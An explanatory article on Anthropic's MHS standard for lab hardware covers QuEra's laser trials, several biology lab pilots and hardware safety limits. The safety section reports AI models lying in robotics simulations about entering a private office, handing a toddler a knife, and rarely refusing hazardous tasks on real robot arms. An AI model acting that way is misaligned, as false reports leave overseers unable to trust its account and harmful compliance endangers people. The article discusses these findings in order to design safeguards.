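### How Claude developed the recovery program

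Before using MHS, QuEra had four specialists write a recovery script by hand. According to noze's summary of a longer QuEra case study, the script copied an expert's actions step by step, succeeded 58 percent of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. QuEra said in a press release that the script handled only the failures the specialists had thought to list.

Claude worked in a loop of four roles, each filled by a new instance of the model. The first instance proposed a way to make recovery faster or more reliable, and the second wrote it into the script. The third ran the script on the real laser and logged every step. The fourth read the log and decided what to change. The loop ran for hundreds of cycles, including overnight. Using a new instance for each role may have helped the fourth judge the log without being influenced by the reasoning behind the script, but QuEra would have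 needed to test other arrangements to confirm this.

Claude's main improvement was to replace the fixed sequence with a decision tree, in which each instrument reading determines the next action. A simplified version might start by measuring the wavelength. If the laser has barely moved, the program adjusts only the piezo. If it has jumped to a nearby mode, the program moves the etalon, and if it has jumped further, the program sweeps the birefringent filter. The real program also changes only one or two controls after a small disturbance. Much of the gain in speed comes from this, because the old script ran the expert's whole routine each time.

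According to the press release, engineers "reviewed every step", while noze describes the loop as running unattended. Both can be true if the engineers read the scripts and logs afterwards. In that case, the limits they had set beforehand would have been the equipment's main protection during the night.

The finished recovery controller is an ordinary program with fixed rules, and it relocks the laser without running an AI model. It serves the same purpose as an MHS code file, and QuEra can keep using it unchanged even if Anthropic changes or withdraws the model that wrote it.

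### Testing the controller on 700 disturbances

QuEra tested the controller on seven classes of disturbance, with 100 trials of each. The controller received no information about which disturbance had occurred. It relocked the laser in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3 percent. Relocking took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the easier classes and roughly 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest.

The controller never reported success when it had failed. This matters almost as much as the success rate, because a laser in the wrong mode can look locked. A false success could let the computer go on producing bad results, whereas an operator can step in when the controller reports a failure.

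QuEra traced all five misses to a condition of the test rig, not the software. That helps in judging Claude's code, but a customer's machine can develop hardware problems too, so 99.3 percent is the fairer figure for the whole system. If the trials were independent, the true rate for these disturbances would probably be between about 98.3 and 99.7 percent. That range is somewhat less certain because the misses shared a cause, which suggests the trials were not fully independent.

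The laser also hopped modes spontaneously 43 times during the pilot and recovered every time without human help. These events are good evidence because nobody had designed them, and the bench stood in a working laboratory with people walking past. The sample is small, though, and a controller that failed on 7 percent of spontaneous hops would still have about a 4 percent chance of recovering from all 43.

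#### How much better than the old script?

The new controller failed in fewer than 1 in 100 trials, compared with 42 in 100 for the old script, and was at least ten times as fast. If each attempt with the old script took 150 seconds and a retry had the same chance of success, recovery would have taken about 260 seconds on average, almost as long as a quick expert needs. In practice, a retry would often have failed for the same reason as the first attempt.

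The two programs may not have faced the same test. noze says the final trials used "the same randomised set of induced disturbances", which could mean the set given to the old script or the one Claude had used during development. If it was Claude's set, the trials would show how well the controller handled kinds of fault Claude had already practised on. Claude's script succeeded 96 percent of the time in its development run.

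Accounts also differ on how long the old script took. QuEra's press release says the four specialists spent two to three weeks writing it, and *Anthropic's Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls* (Gonzales, 2026) repeats this. noze says the same group spent several months. The longer figure might include planning and testing, but none of the accounts explains the difference. QuEra's figure is safer to use.

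The choice affects how much time Claude appears to have saved. QuEra says the new pilot also took "weeks" to bring up. If the old script took two to three weeks, Claude may have produced a much better controller, but not much sooner. It may still have saved the specialists time, since it could work through the night while they did something else.

The comparison also involves several differences at once. The specialists had written a fixed sequence, whereas Claude wrote a decision tree and could test it on the laser hundreds of times. Engineers with an automated test bench might also have improved their script considerably. QuEra calls the live test bench the pilot's "single biggest enabler".

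MHS's contribution is even harder to judge. The old script already controlled the laser, so the equipment had a programmable interface before MHS, and Claude could in principle have used it to run the same loop. To measure the effect of MHS, QuEra would have had to give Claude the same task with and without it.

### Tuning the lock

QuEra's future Libra computers are meant to run programs for hours or days, and a laser fault in the middle of a run could corrupt the result beyond what error correction can repair. Restoring the laser's lock in six seconds would not be enough for these machines, so it is more valuable to prevent the lock from dropping at all.

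QuEra therefore asked Claude to improve the lock's feedback settings. According to noze, there were 12 of them, all belonging to PID control, a standard method that calculates each correction from three terms:

correction = *P* × current error + *I* × accumulated past error + *D* × rate of change of the error

The first term responds to the current error, the second removes a lasting offset, and the third damps rapid changes. *P*, *I* and *D* are the numbers an engineer tunes. The laser wanders if they are too low, and the feedback overshoots and adds noise if they are too high. They also affect one another, so an engineer cannot find the best value for each one separately.

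Testing every combination of five values for each of 12 settings would take about 244 million tests. Claude ran roughly 12,500, first finding which settings mattered most and then searching among them. Some combinations made the laser lose its lock, but the system detected this each time and restored the earlier values. No test caused a mode hop.

QuEra then ran the laser unattended for about 19 hours with Claude's settings, and the lock never dropped. Previously it had dropped 1.6 times per hour, which would have meant about 30 drops over the same period. The improvement is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but a test of less than a day cannot show how slower changes, such as ageing parts, affect the lock.

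#### Fivefold or tenfold?

The published noise figures use different measures and starting points.

| What QuEra compared | Reported change | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Residual frequency noise at the first wavelength, before and after Claude's tuning | Cut fivefold | QuEra |
| Residual error of a specialist's settings and Claude's | 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts, about tenfold | noze |
| Noise at a second wavelength, before and after Claude's tuning | Cut about tenfold | QuEra |
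| A measure of linewidth (how far the light spreads in frequency), for a specialist's settings and Claude's | 58 to 21 kilohertz, about 2.8-fold | QuEra |

The fivefold and tenfold figures probably come from different runs. noze says the tenfold reduction took 363 experiments over 16 unattended hours. That resembles QuEra's account of the work at the second wavelength, where Claude found new settings in a single overnight run and made the lock about ten times quieter. The fivefold figure came from the work at the first wavelength, which involved thousands of evaluations.

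However, noze follows the tenfold figure with a comparison against a specialist, which QuEra describes as part of the work at the first wavelength. noze may have combined two runs on the same laser, or both figures could describe the first wavelength in different ways, with each of the 363 "experiments" containing about 34 evaluations. Converting between the size of the noise and its power would not explain the difference, because a tenfold cut in size is a hundredfold cut in power, and a tenfold cut in power is a roughly threefold cut in size.

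#### The independent measurement

The error signal can shrink tenfold without the light becoming ten times steadier. The feedback uses that signal to correct the laser, so if the detector adds its own noise, the feedback will move the laser to cancel it. This reduces the error signal but makes the light less steady.

Physicists at JILA, a research institute in Boulder, also needed a separate measurement to find a different problem. Strontium atoms revealed an unexpected spike of noise in a laser that seemed to be working correctly (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025). The noise occurred because a vibration-control device had accidentally been switched off.

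QuEra checked Claude's work with a phase noise analyser that was outside the feedback system and that Claude could not influence. A specialist also retuned the laser from scratch without seeing Claude's settings. The two sets of settings performed equally well across most of the measured range. A careful manual retune could therefore achieve much of what Claude did, even if Claude's settings were far better than the ones in use before.

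The exception was a resonance near 220 kilohertz, where the specialist's settings made the laser noisier than it was with no lock. Feedback can add noise when its corrections arrive late. At 220 kilohertz, one oscillation lasts about 4.5 microseconds, so a correction delayed by half that time pushes in the wrong direction. Claude's settings reduced the noise there roughly a thousandfold.

QuEra says the resonance did not appear on the instruments people normally watch while tuning, but the automated procedure scored the whole spectrum every time. Some of Claude's advantage therefore came from the scoring. A specialist with the same full-spectrum display might have noticed the resonance, and a conventional optimisation program might have removed it. Claude also used far more laser time than a specialist, who normally takes 15 to 30 minutes per tune.

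The best evidence that the method saves time comes from the second wavelength. QuEra says commissioning a new wavelength normally takes weeks of hands-on work, while Claude did it in one night and the lock passed every acceptance test. But Claude already had the safety limits, calibrations and maps of the important settings from the first wavelength. Another laboratory starting with its own laser would have to produce these before it could work as quickly.

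Unlike the recovery controller, the tuning procedure still used Claude while it ran. QuEra planned to turn it into a standalone program as well.

### From the test bench to working computers

QuEra said that it had validated the laser controller on a dedicated test bench and intended to install it on live machines next. When MHS launched, QuEra had therefore not yet shown that the controller could reduce downtime on a computer with paying customers. Anthropic described the trial less precisely, writing that QuEra had given an agent control over parts of the laser system "inside its quantum machines".

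The results are strong evidence that Claude can write a reliable recovery program for this laser. Other titanium-sapphire lasers have similar layers of controls and can also settle in the wrong mode, so the method could well work on them. Their thresholds and delays will differ, so each laboratory would need to repeat the tests. The method would be harder to use on equipment that is more easily damaged by a bad setting, because it depended on Claude making many mistakes that could be reversed.

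QuEra also had reasons to present the trial favourably. It sells quantum computers and wants customers to believe they can run the machines without a laser specialist on site. It chose the disturbances, defined success and measured the results. The blind trials and the separate noise measurement make mistakes less likely, but they do not replace a test by another laboratory.

### Hardware faults and overnight pauses

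QuEra says in its press release that "little or no expert guidance is required" after the pilot. This is plausible for the disturbances the controller can handle, but noze reports that Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware. Claude understood the rig through its software, so a loose mount or a dirty mirror might show up only as odd readings, while a person in the room could look at the mirror or touch the mount.

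This weakness matters more for customers than for QuEra, whose engineers work near the test bench. A customer far from any laser specialist could use the controller to recover from a mode hop but would still need help with a failing component. The five misses in the formal trials also came from the condition of the rig, which suggests hardware problems may account for a growing share of failures as the software improves.

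Claude also stopped to ask for human approval before any action it considered even slightly risky. At night, this could leave the experiment waiting until morning. At the 363-experiment run's average pace of about one every 2.6 minutes, a seven-hour pause would mean roughly 160 fewer experiments. QuEra's team accepted the delays, writing that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough".

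## Trials in biology laboratories, 2026

Five early users of MHS connected it to equipment that handles liquids, plates and tubes, while another, QuEra, worked on a laser. Genentech tuned a pipetting robot, Carnegie Mellon measured dose-response curves, and Automata had Claude find a misplaced rack. The University of Washington and Tetsuwan Scientific ran machines that copy DNA. Most of the published figures come from the partners' own accounts, which noze summarises.

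### Genentech: choosing a pipetting speed

Genentech's proof of concept automated the BCA protein assay, and part of the work was deciding how fast the liquid handler should move each liquid. In many liquid handlers, a piston moves a column of air, which pulls liquid into a plastic tip. Water follows the piston almost at once, but a thick protein solution lags, so the tip carries too little if the robot lifts it too soon. Emptying the tip too fast also leaves a film of solution on the inside.

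Claude had to find a good speed for transferring water and another for a solution of bovine serum albumin (BSA), the protein in the assay's known samples. It tried a speed, examined the result and adjusted. The score was the root-mean-square error (RMSE) relative to a transfer that an expert had made on the same plate. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference, so it gives large errors extra weight.

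| Liquid | Speed Claude chose (microlitres per second) | RMSE | Time to move 100 microlitres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | About 140 | 0.016 | 0.7 seconds |
| BSA solution | 10 | 0.181 | 10 seconds |

noze gives no unit for the RMSE, so it is impossible to say what percentage of the volume went astray. If both figures use the same unit, the error was about 11 times larger for the protein. The slower speed also takes time. A robot with one tip would need 16 minutes to release 100 microlitres of BSA solution into each of 96 wells, compared with just over a minute for water.

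The protein result matters more to the assay because the laboratory uses the BSA samples to draw the curve that gives every other concentration. Small errors also build up when a robot makes these samples by repeated dilution. If the robot is meant to halve the concentration six times but delivers 5 percent too little BSA solution each time, with the right amount of diluent, the weakest sample will contain about 14 percent less protein than labeled.

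Genentech's automation experts confirmed that both speeds were reasonable for their equipment. This was a weaker check than QuEra's, in which a specialist retuned the laser without seeing Claude's settings. Because the target was an expert's transfer, the test could show that Claude matched an expert but not that it did better.

#### The bubble failure

Claude recovered by itself when the robot failed to pick up a tip or detect liquid, but it had more difficulty with bubbles. Bubbles change the volume a tip draws up and cause errors in the sensors that find the liquid's surface. They can also scatter light away from the plate reader's detector. The reader records that light as absorbed by the sample, so a well with bubbles can appear to contain more protein than it does.

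When the robot reported a bubble error, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings. Each attempt stirred the liquid and made more bubbles, although retrying often works for software faults. Researchers explained the cause to Claude and advised it to move to a clean well and mix fewer times. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson was added to reusable skills for handling liquids.

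With those skills, the next user should not have to repeat the explanation. But they cover only one kind of failure, and a clot in a tip or a warped plate might need another expert. Anthropic acknowledges the wider problem and attributes it to Claude learning about the physical world through text and images.

Anthropic also told TNW that a Genentech scientist had sent Claude a PDF of an experiment and that Claude had carried it out autonomously. TNW does not identify the experiment, so this may have been a different run from the one with the bubbles. A PDF is a convenient way to give instructions, but it contains only what the scientist thought to write down, and few written protocols cover every problem, such as each kind of foam, that can come up during a run.

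### Carnegie Mellon: three computers and a dose-response curve

The Carnegie Mellon team had a CyBio FeliX liquid handler, a Varioskan LUX plate reader, a Spinnaker robotic arm and several cameras, spread across three computers with incompatible interfaces. Writing the drivers from scratch, along with the coordinating software, took about eight hours. According to noze, an equipment vendor usually needs several weeks.

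That comparison probably exaggerates the saving. The weeks a vendor takes may include waiting for an engineer to visit, testing the finished system and training staff, and the customer usually gets support afterwards. It is also unclear how much of the code Claude wrote and how much the researchers wrote. Even so, eight hours is fast for a set of machines that included a plate reader with only on-screen controls. A software update that moves a button could break the plate reader's driver.

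#### What a dose-response curve measures

The team used the equipment to find out how a response changes with the dose of a substance. Labii, whose software fits such curves, describes them using a baseline at zero dose, a plateau where a higher dose has no further effect, and the dose that produces half the maximum response. A common equation for the curve is:

response = baseline + (plateau − baseline) / (1 + (half-maximum dose / dose)^*h*)

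The number *h* sets how steeply the curve rises. With a baseline of 0, a plateau of 100, a half-maximum dose of 10 and an *h* of 1, doses of 1, 10 and 100 give responses of about 9, 50 and 91. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic dose scale, where each step multiplies the dose by the same amount.

Researchers often make the doses by serial dilution, diluting a strong solution step by step. If the top concentration is too low, the curve never reaches its plateau, and if it is too high, many wells give nearly the same reading.

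#### Why the agent repeated the experiment

The first run began at 200 micrograms per millilitre. According to noze, it "saturated" and fitted poorly, with an R² below 0.9. R² measures how much of the variation in the readings a fitted curve accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the curve) / (sum of squared distances from the average reading)

R² is 1 for a curve that passes through every point and 0 for one that predicts no better than the average reading.

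The agent discarded the plate and repeated the experiment on a fresh one, with a top concentration of 100 micrograms per millilitre. It then accepted the result without human intervention.

noze does not explain what had saturated. An S-shaped curve already has a plateau, so levelling off would not by itself cause a poor fit. The plate reader may have reached the highest value it could measure, or the agent may have fitted a straight line. These invented readings show how a straight line would fail:

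| Concentration (micrograms per millilitre) | Reading | Value on the best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.48 |
| 200 | 2.2 | 2.42 |

The readings' squared distances from the line add up to 0.39, and their squared distances from the average add up to 1.97, so R² is 1 − 0.39/1.97, or 0.80. Without the reading at the highest concentration, the other three lie exactly on a line and R² rises to 1. Reducing the top concentration to 100, as the agent did, would solve the problem.

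A scientist would probably have made the same decision, and a short program could have made it by halving the top concentration whenever the fit was poor and the highest readings were flat. The agent's advantage would be clearer in a case nobody had anticipated.

An agent that can discard plates until R² passes a threshold may throw away a result that is untidy but real. A laboratory can guard against this by keeping the data from every rejected plate, along with the agent's reason for the rejection. A high R² also does not prove that the readings are right, because it stays the same if the plate reader measures every well too high by the same percentage.

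Anthropic says the team ran these experiments about three times faster than before. It does not describe the earlier procedure, so the speedup could come from automation in general. If researchers previously carried plates between the machines by hand, a conventional scheduler might have saved much of that time.

#### Six faults

The Carnegie Mellon team also created six faults to test the system's response: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device the software could not reach, and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

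The rotated plate is a particularly useful test because the later data may not reveal the mistake. If a dilution series runs across the plate from strong to weak, turning the plate around reverses the series. An S-shaped curve can fit the reversed readings just as well, with the opposite slope, so checking R² would not catch the mistake.

Six successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. If the system misses a fraction *p* of faults and the tests are independent, its chance of blocking six in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.39. The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

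| Faults blocked, with no misses | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The researchers chose the six faults, but this calculation treats them as a random sample of everything that could go wrong. For a simple check, such as whether somebody has pressed the emergency stop, 39 percent is probably too pessimistic, because software that follows a fixed rule should give the same answer every time. Recognising a rotated plate from a camera image is less predictable because lighting and reflections vary, so one success is weak evidence of how often that check would work.

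The system could also detect all six faults before it started moving. The test did not cover a plate that slips from the arm halfway to the reader, or a sample that starts to foam. The completed experiments show that the system did not block everything, but noze does not report how often it stopped when nothing was wrong.

noze credits the driver's limits with stopping the faults. That seems likely for the emergency stop. A liquid handler's own driver would not necessarily know that a camera elsewhere had disconnected, so the coordinating software may have handled some of the checks.

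### University of Washington: supervising a DNA-copying run

Zihao Song, a PhD student in the Baker and Pinglay labs, connected six instruments in under a week, or about a day per instrument, including writing the drivers. That pace, together with Carnegie Mellon's eight hours, supports Anthropic's claim that integration can take hours. The best evidence that it can take "minutes" is the camera Ruetten added at Janelia, but that microscope was already using MHS.

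Song's result also suggests that a laboratory may not need a professional automation engineer to use MHS. However, the result depends on one person's skills, and Song had early access to the standard and presumably to the people developing it. Someone with less programming experience might take much longer.

One of Song's projects was a dashboard for monitoring the instruments remotely. Another had an agent supervise quantitative PCR (qPCR), a version of PCR that measures DNA while copying it. A dye glows when it binds to DNA, and the machine records the light after each cycle of heating and cooling. Under ideal conditions, the DNA doubles every cycle, so 1,000 copies become about a million after 10 cycles. The light is at first too faint to detect, then rises steeply, and levels off as the ingredients run out.

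The agent watched these curves and stopped the run at what Anthropic calls "the right moment", which depends on the purpose of the run. If a laboratory only wants to know how much DNA was present, it can stop once the curve has clearly risen. In a run of 40 cycles of 90 seconds each, stopping at cycle 25 saves about 22 minutes. A laboratory that wants to use the copied DNA should stop before the curve levels off, because extra cycles can produce unwanted by-products.

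A fixed rule could stop the machine when the light reaches a chosen level. An agent might handle an oddly shaped curve better than the rule would, but in both cases the wells usually share one heating block, so they all have to stop together. If one sample starts with a thousand times as much DNA as another, it reaches any given level about ten cycles earlier, so no single stopping point will suit both.

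Song also used MHS to pass plates between the liquid handler and a robotic arm built with LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library. Anthropic describes the handoffs as "collision-free" but doesn't say how many there were. Even 100 handoffs without a collision would be consistent with a collision rate as high as 3 percent, by the same calculation as for Carnegie Mellon's faults.

### Tetsuwan: one protocol for different machines

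Tetsuwan Scientific added MHS to ResearchOS, its platform for automated biology, and used it to run qPCR for a citizen-science project on pollution in San Pedro Creek in California. Laboratories often use qPCR to test water for DNA from faecal bacteria. Anthropic describes how the equipment ran but reports no findings about the creek.

A scientist can write a ResearchOS protocol without naming the machines it uses. Given an instruction to spin a tube at 15,000 revolutions per minute for five minutes, ResearchOS searches the network for a suitable centrifuge and converts the instruction into that machine's settings. The protocol can stay the same if the laboratory replaces its centrifuge.

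This works less well for speeds than for times or temperatures. The force on a sample also depends on how far the tube is from the centre of the centrifuge:

force (in multiples of gravity) = 0.00001118 × radius in centimetres × (revolutions per minute)²

At 15,000 revolutions per minute, a tube 8 centimetres from the centre experiences about 20,000 times the force of gravity, while one at 10 centimetres experiences about 25,000. Two centrifuges given the same speed can therefore apply different forces to the sample. ResearchOS could correct for this only if it were given the intended force or the original machine's radius. A scientist who wants a protocol to work on any centrifuge should specify the force.

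#### A bubble in a tube

During one run, a camera detected bubbles in a tube that the robotic arm was holding. The tube contained master mix, the blend of ingredients that goes into every qPCR reaction. The system searched the laboratory for other connected devices and found a centrifuge. It then proposed on Slack, a workplace chat service, to move the tube there and spin it gently. noze does not report whether anybody approved the proposal or whether the spin removed the bubbles.

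Tetsuwan's system responded better than Claude did at Genentech. The camera may account for much of the difference, since an image shows bubbles directly, while an error from a liquid handler can have many causes. Tetsuwan may also have given its system information about bubbles beforehand. The two incidents involved different equipment and tasks, so they can't show which explanation is correct. Genentech could easily test the camera's effect by giving Claude an image along with each error and seeing whether it still retried in the same well.

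Connecting the devices through a common standard also helped, because the system could look for solutions that used a machine outside the original step. Proposing the centrifuge would have been harder if the arm's software had no information about it.

#### Predicting how precisely a robot dispenses

Tetsuwan also measured how precisely its equipment dispensed liquid, to tune the compiler that turns a protocol into machine commands. The tests covered 9,143 dispenses of four liquids under 1,508 conditions, about six per condition. They focused partly on multi-dispensing, in which a robot fills a tip once and releases the liquid in several portions.

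The resulting model predicted the precision of multi-dispensing about 12 percent more accurately than the manufacturer's specification. This figure measures the accuracy of the prediction, not of the robot's dispensing. A better prediction helps the compiler choose between a fast method and a more precise one, and any improvement in the experiment would come from those choices.

Tetsuwan's model gave the better prediction in 31 of 45 runs. noze reports a p-value of about 0.001 from a sign test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided. If the other 14 runs were all losses, the p-value would be about 0.016. A few ties could explain the difference, because a sign test leaves them out. The improvement is unlikely to be chance in either case, but the evidence is weaker if there were no ties.

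### Automata: finding a missing rack

Automata's trial was about recovering from mistakes people make when loading equipment. Most scheduling programs stop when a robotic arm reaches for something that isn't there, and an overnight experiment may then wait until morning. Automata (2026) says misplaced labware, such as plates and racks, causes roughly 80 percent of the errors associated with its robotic arm.

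In the demonstration, the arm went to collect a rack of tubes, but the rack was not there. Automata's LINQ software called Claude through MHS, and cameras on the bench confirmed that the rack was missing. It was in the centrifuge. Claude proposed that the arm move it to the scanner and repeat the failed scan. LINQ assessed the proposal and added it to the run's schedule. After another camera check, the experiment continued without an operator.

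Carnegie Mellon's system also found a plate missing and did not start. Stopping is safer when nobody knows why something is missing. A rack may be in the centrifuge because somebody loaded it in the wrong place or because an earlier step did not finish. Scanning its barcode can confirm that the arm has the right rack, but not whether the centrifuge has spun the samples, so the system needs a record of completed steps to decide whether to continue.

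Dividing the work between Claude and LINQ provides some protection. If Claude proposes a move to an occupied position, for example, LINQ can reject it. However, LINQ might not reject a plan that is possible but harmful, such as mixing a foaming sample again.

The 80 percent figure measures how common the problem is and includes cases Claude cannot fix, because some missing items will be outside the cameras' view or beyond the arm's reach. Automata also gives examples of problems that still need a person, including an incorrectly arranged liquid handler and a room too hot for an incubator to hold its temperature. In these cases, Claude is supposed to identify the cause so that the operator can fix it sooner.

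QIAGEN is trying a similar approach on QIAsymphony Connect, its machine for purifying DNA and RNA. In its working proof of concept, agents help diagnose faults and guide operators through recovery. Because a person carries out the repair, a bad suggestion is less likely to damage a sample.

### Measurements and demonstrations

The trials produced measurements of setup time, speed and accuracy, but some had much better comparisons than others.

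| Measurement | Reported result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Setup time, Carnegie Mellon | About eight hours | A vendor's usual several weeks |
| Setup time, University of Washington | Six instruments in under a week | None given |
| Speed, Carnegie Mellon | About three times faster | An earlier procedure, not described |
| Pipetting accuracy, Genentech | RMSE of 0.016 for water and 0.181 for BSA | An expert's transfer on the same plate |
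| Prediction of dispensing precision, Tetsuwan | About 12 percent more accurate | The manufacturer's specification |

Genentech and Tetsuwan made clear comparisons, but neither compared an agent using MHS with one using the machines' existing interfaces, so their results concern Claude or Tetsuwan's software more than the standard. Setup time is the best evidence for MHS, since its main purpose is connecting devices, but an agent that writes code quickly could have reduced that time without a new standard.

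The other results are demonstrations. Song's agent stopped a qPCR run, Tetsuwan's system proposed a way to remove bubbles, and Automata's recovered a rack. These show that each task is possible, but not how often the systems succeed, which a laboratory would need to know before leaving an experiment overnight. Carnegie Mellon's test of six faults falls between a demonstration and a measurement of reliability, because the team recorded every outcome but tried each fault only once, as far as noze reports.

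All these results come from partners that Anthropic invited. Forlini reports that only a "handful" of laboratories and manufacturers had access during development, and Buntz calls the deployments early. Tetsuwan and Automata sell laboratory automation, so they benefit from favourable publicity. noze praises the partners for describing their failures, and Genentech's account of the bubbles is useful, but accounts of problems within a successful trial do not show whether other trials failed altogether.

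The Carnegie Mellon team plans to publish its drivers, which would allow a more independent test. Another laboratory with the same three machines could install them, time the setup and repeat the six faults many times. If the drivers worked with few changes, that would also be the first good evidence that laboratories can share integration work instead of each repeating it.

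## Safeguards against accidents and the restricted preview

An agent that runs laboratory equipment for long enough will eventually choose a bad setting. MHS is designed to make many such mistakes harmless by having each device declare limits that agents must work within. These include bounds on settings, emergency stops, and interlocks, which block an action until a condition is met, such as a door being closed. Anthropic restricted access to the standard partly so that it could work on safety with its partners before releasing it to everyone.

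### Why the limits sit outside the model

A model that responds safely in conversation can still act unsafely when it controls a machine. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when the situations were written hypotheticals, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use.

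The study also found that Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. To find out what happened overnight, a laboratory should therefore check a log of the commands each device received rather than rely on the agent's summary.

Models also rarely refuse dangerous requests when they control a robot. In September 2026, the group Robocurve gave three AI models control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly asked them to carry out five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task, according to *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026). *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) gives a slightly worse result in its headline. If every refusal prevented an attempt, the models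 could have attempted the task in at most 93 percent of trials, so the two accounts must count attempts differently.

Robocurve's requests were deliberately harmful, but a scientist can also ask for something dangerous by accident, for example by naming the wrong chemical in a protocol. According to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford argue that efforts to align AI with human values are falling "dangerously short" in robotics.

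A limit that the driver enforces still holds when the agent misreads an image or follows a mistaken instruction.

### The four rules for ScanImage

MBF Bioscience has published the most specific account of such limits. It describes four rules for the MHS interface to ScanImage, its microscope program, and for vDAQ, the hardware ScanImage uses to control the microscope. The company has not published results from testing the rules.

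#### Checking the whole configuration

ScanImage validates the full configuration before it prepares the microscope to record. This can catch combinations that a separate check on each setting would miss. A laser-scanning microscope builds its image by swinging a mirror back and forth, for example, and the mirror's greatest acceleration depends on both the width and the frequency of the swing:

greatest acceleration = width × (2π × frequency)²

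The width of a swing is the angle from its centre to one end. Suppose the limits allow widths of up to 10 degrees and frequencies of up to 1,000 swings per second. Swinging the mirror at both maximums takes 25 times the acceleration needed for the same width at 200 swings per second. That could damage the mirror even though both settings are within their limits. MBF Bioscience does not list the combinations that ScanImage checks.

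#### Few changes during a run

An agent can change only a "deliberately short" list of settings once recording has begun. A short list leaves fewer conflicts to anticipate, since every change could conflict with another setting. For example, twenty adjustable settings form 190 pairs that could conflict, compared with six pairs for four settings. But an agent may have to end a recording to change anything else, which could spoil an experiment on a living animal.

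#### An emergency stop that does not wait

The emergency stop reaches the hardware immediately, without waiting behind other commands. If a script had sent 200 commands that take 50 milliseconds each, a stop command at the back of the queue would wait ten seconds. A microscope lens moving towards the tissue at half a millimetre per second would travel another 5 millimetres in that time, which is more than the gap many lenses leave above a sample.

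#### No operation before commissioning

The MHS interface does not work until somebody has properly commissioned ScanImage. MBF Bioscience does not define commissioning here, but it usually includes setting up, calibrating and testing the equipment. A limit applies to the number in the software, which may not match the physical quantity if the equipment is poorly calibrated. If the software reports 50 milliwatts when the laser delivers 100, a 50-milliwatt limit allows twice the intended power.

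### Which errors the limits would catch

Declared limits work best against values that are clearly out of range, such as a request for 95 °C from a heating block with a maximum of 70 °C. They don't catch mistakes within the range. If an agent means to focus a microscope 150 micrometres below the surface but swaps two digits and requests 510 micrometres, a driver with a maximum of 600 will accept the request.

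#### A wrong limit in the file

The driver cannot protect equipment if a limit is wrong. If a laboratory wants to restrict a robotic arm to 0.25 metres per second but somebody types 2.5, the agent can move the arm at ten times the intended limit without breaking any rules.

Storing the manufacturer's speed limit separately would reduce the damage if the laboratory's own limit is wrong. If the manufacturer allows 1 metre per second and the driver always applies the lower of the two limits, the arm cannot move faster than that. This is still four times the speed the laboratory intended, so a second person should check the laboratory's limit and test the arm, first without anyone nearby.

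A correct limit can also become wrong when equipment changes. A longer microscope lens, for example, may hit the sample even within the old limit on how far the lens can descend. ScanImage's commissioning rule should help when a microscope is first set up, but MBF Bioscience does not say whether the laboratory must commission the software again after changing the lens.

#### A harmful sequence of permitted steps

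Some accidents involve only permitted commands. During Project Fetch, Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, the team using Claude told its robot to move forward at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. According to Anthropic, the robot followed the instruction and ran towards the other team until someone grabbed it and switched it off. The speed and duration were both ordinary. To prevent the accident, the software would have needed to multiply them and compare the resulting distance with the space available.

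Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle. The movement is the same whether the water goes into a mug or onto a child's hand, so a limit on the kettle's speed or angle cannot block one without blocking the other. Laboratories face the same problem. A liquid handler may be allowed to dispense a millilitre of bleach and a millilitre of acid, but mixing them releases toxic chlorine gas. Its driver could prevent this only if it had a record of what each container held and a rule against combining bleach with acid.

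Damage can also build up over many steps that are each acceptable. A ten-minute recording may be safe for living tissue, but an agent that repeats it 40 times overnight exposes the tissue to the laser for more than six and a half hours. A limit on each recording would not prevent this, but the driver could keep a running total and stop at a maximum dose.

Current models are prone to this kind of mistake. Ilie and colleagues found that they still failed at robotics tasks that required a stable memory of where things were, and at long open-loop plans, in which a robot carries out many steps without checking the results. A badly written code file would make the laboratory's equipment run open-loop too.

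#### A physical fault that the sensors miss

If the temperature sensor on a heating block comes loose and reads 25 °C, the block keeps heating to reach its 37 °C target. The target and the reading are both within the permitted range, even though the block may be well above 100 °C.

The driver could detect this by comparing the reading with the expected temperature. If the block normally warms by about 4 °C per minute at full power, and the reading has barely moved after three minutes, the driver should switch off the heater. A separate thermal fuse, which cuts the power when it gets too hot, would work even if the driver had no such check.

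A loose sensor triggers no error report, unlike the bubbles at Genentech, where the robot reported an error and Claude misinterpreted it. Carnegie Mellon's test of six faults did not include one like the loose sensor.

#### Small errors

Outside researchers, including Kaoutar El Maghraoui of IBM, are also concerned about small errors. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day, 99 percent of them correctly, would make 100 mistakes. An experiment with 100 steps, each with an independent 1 percent chance of error, would have a 63 percent chance of at least one error.

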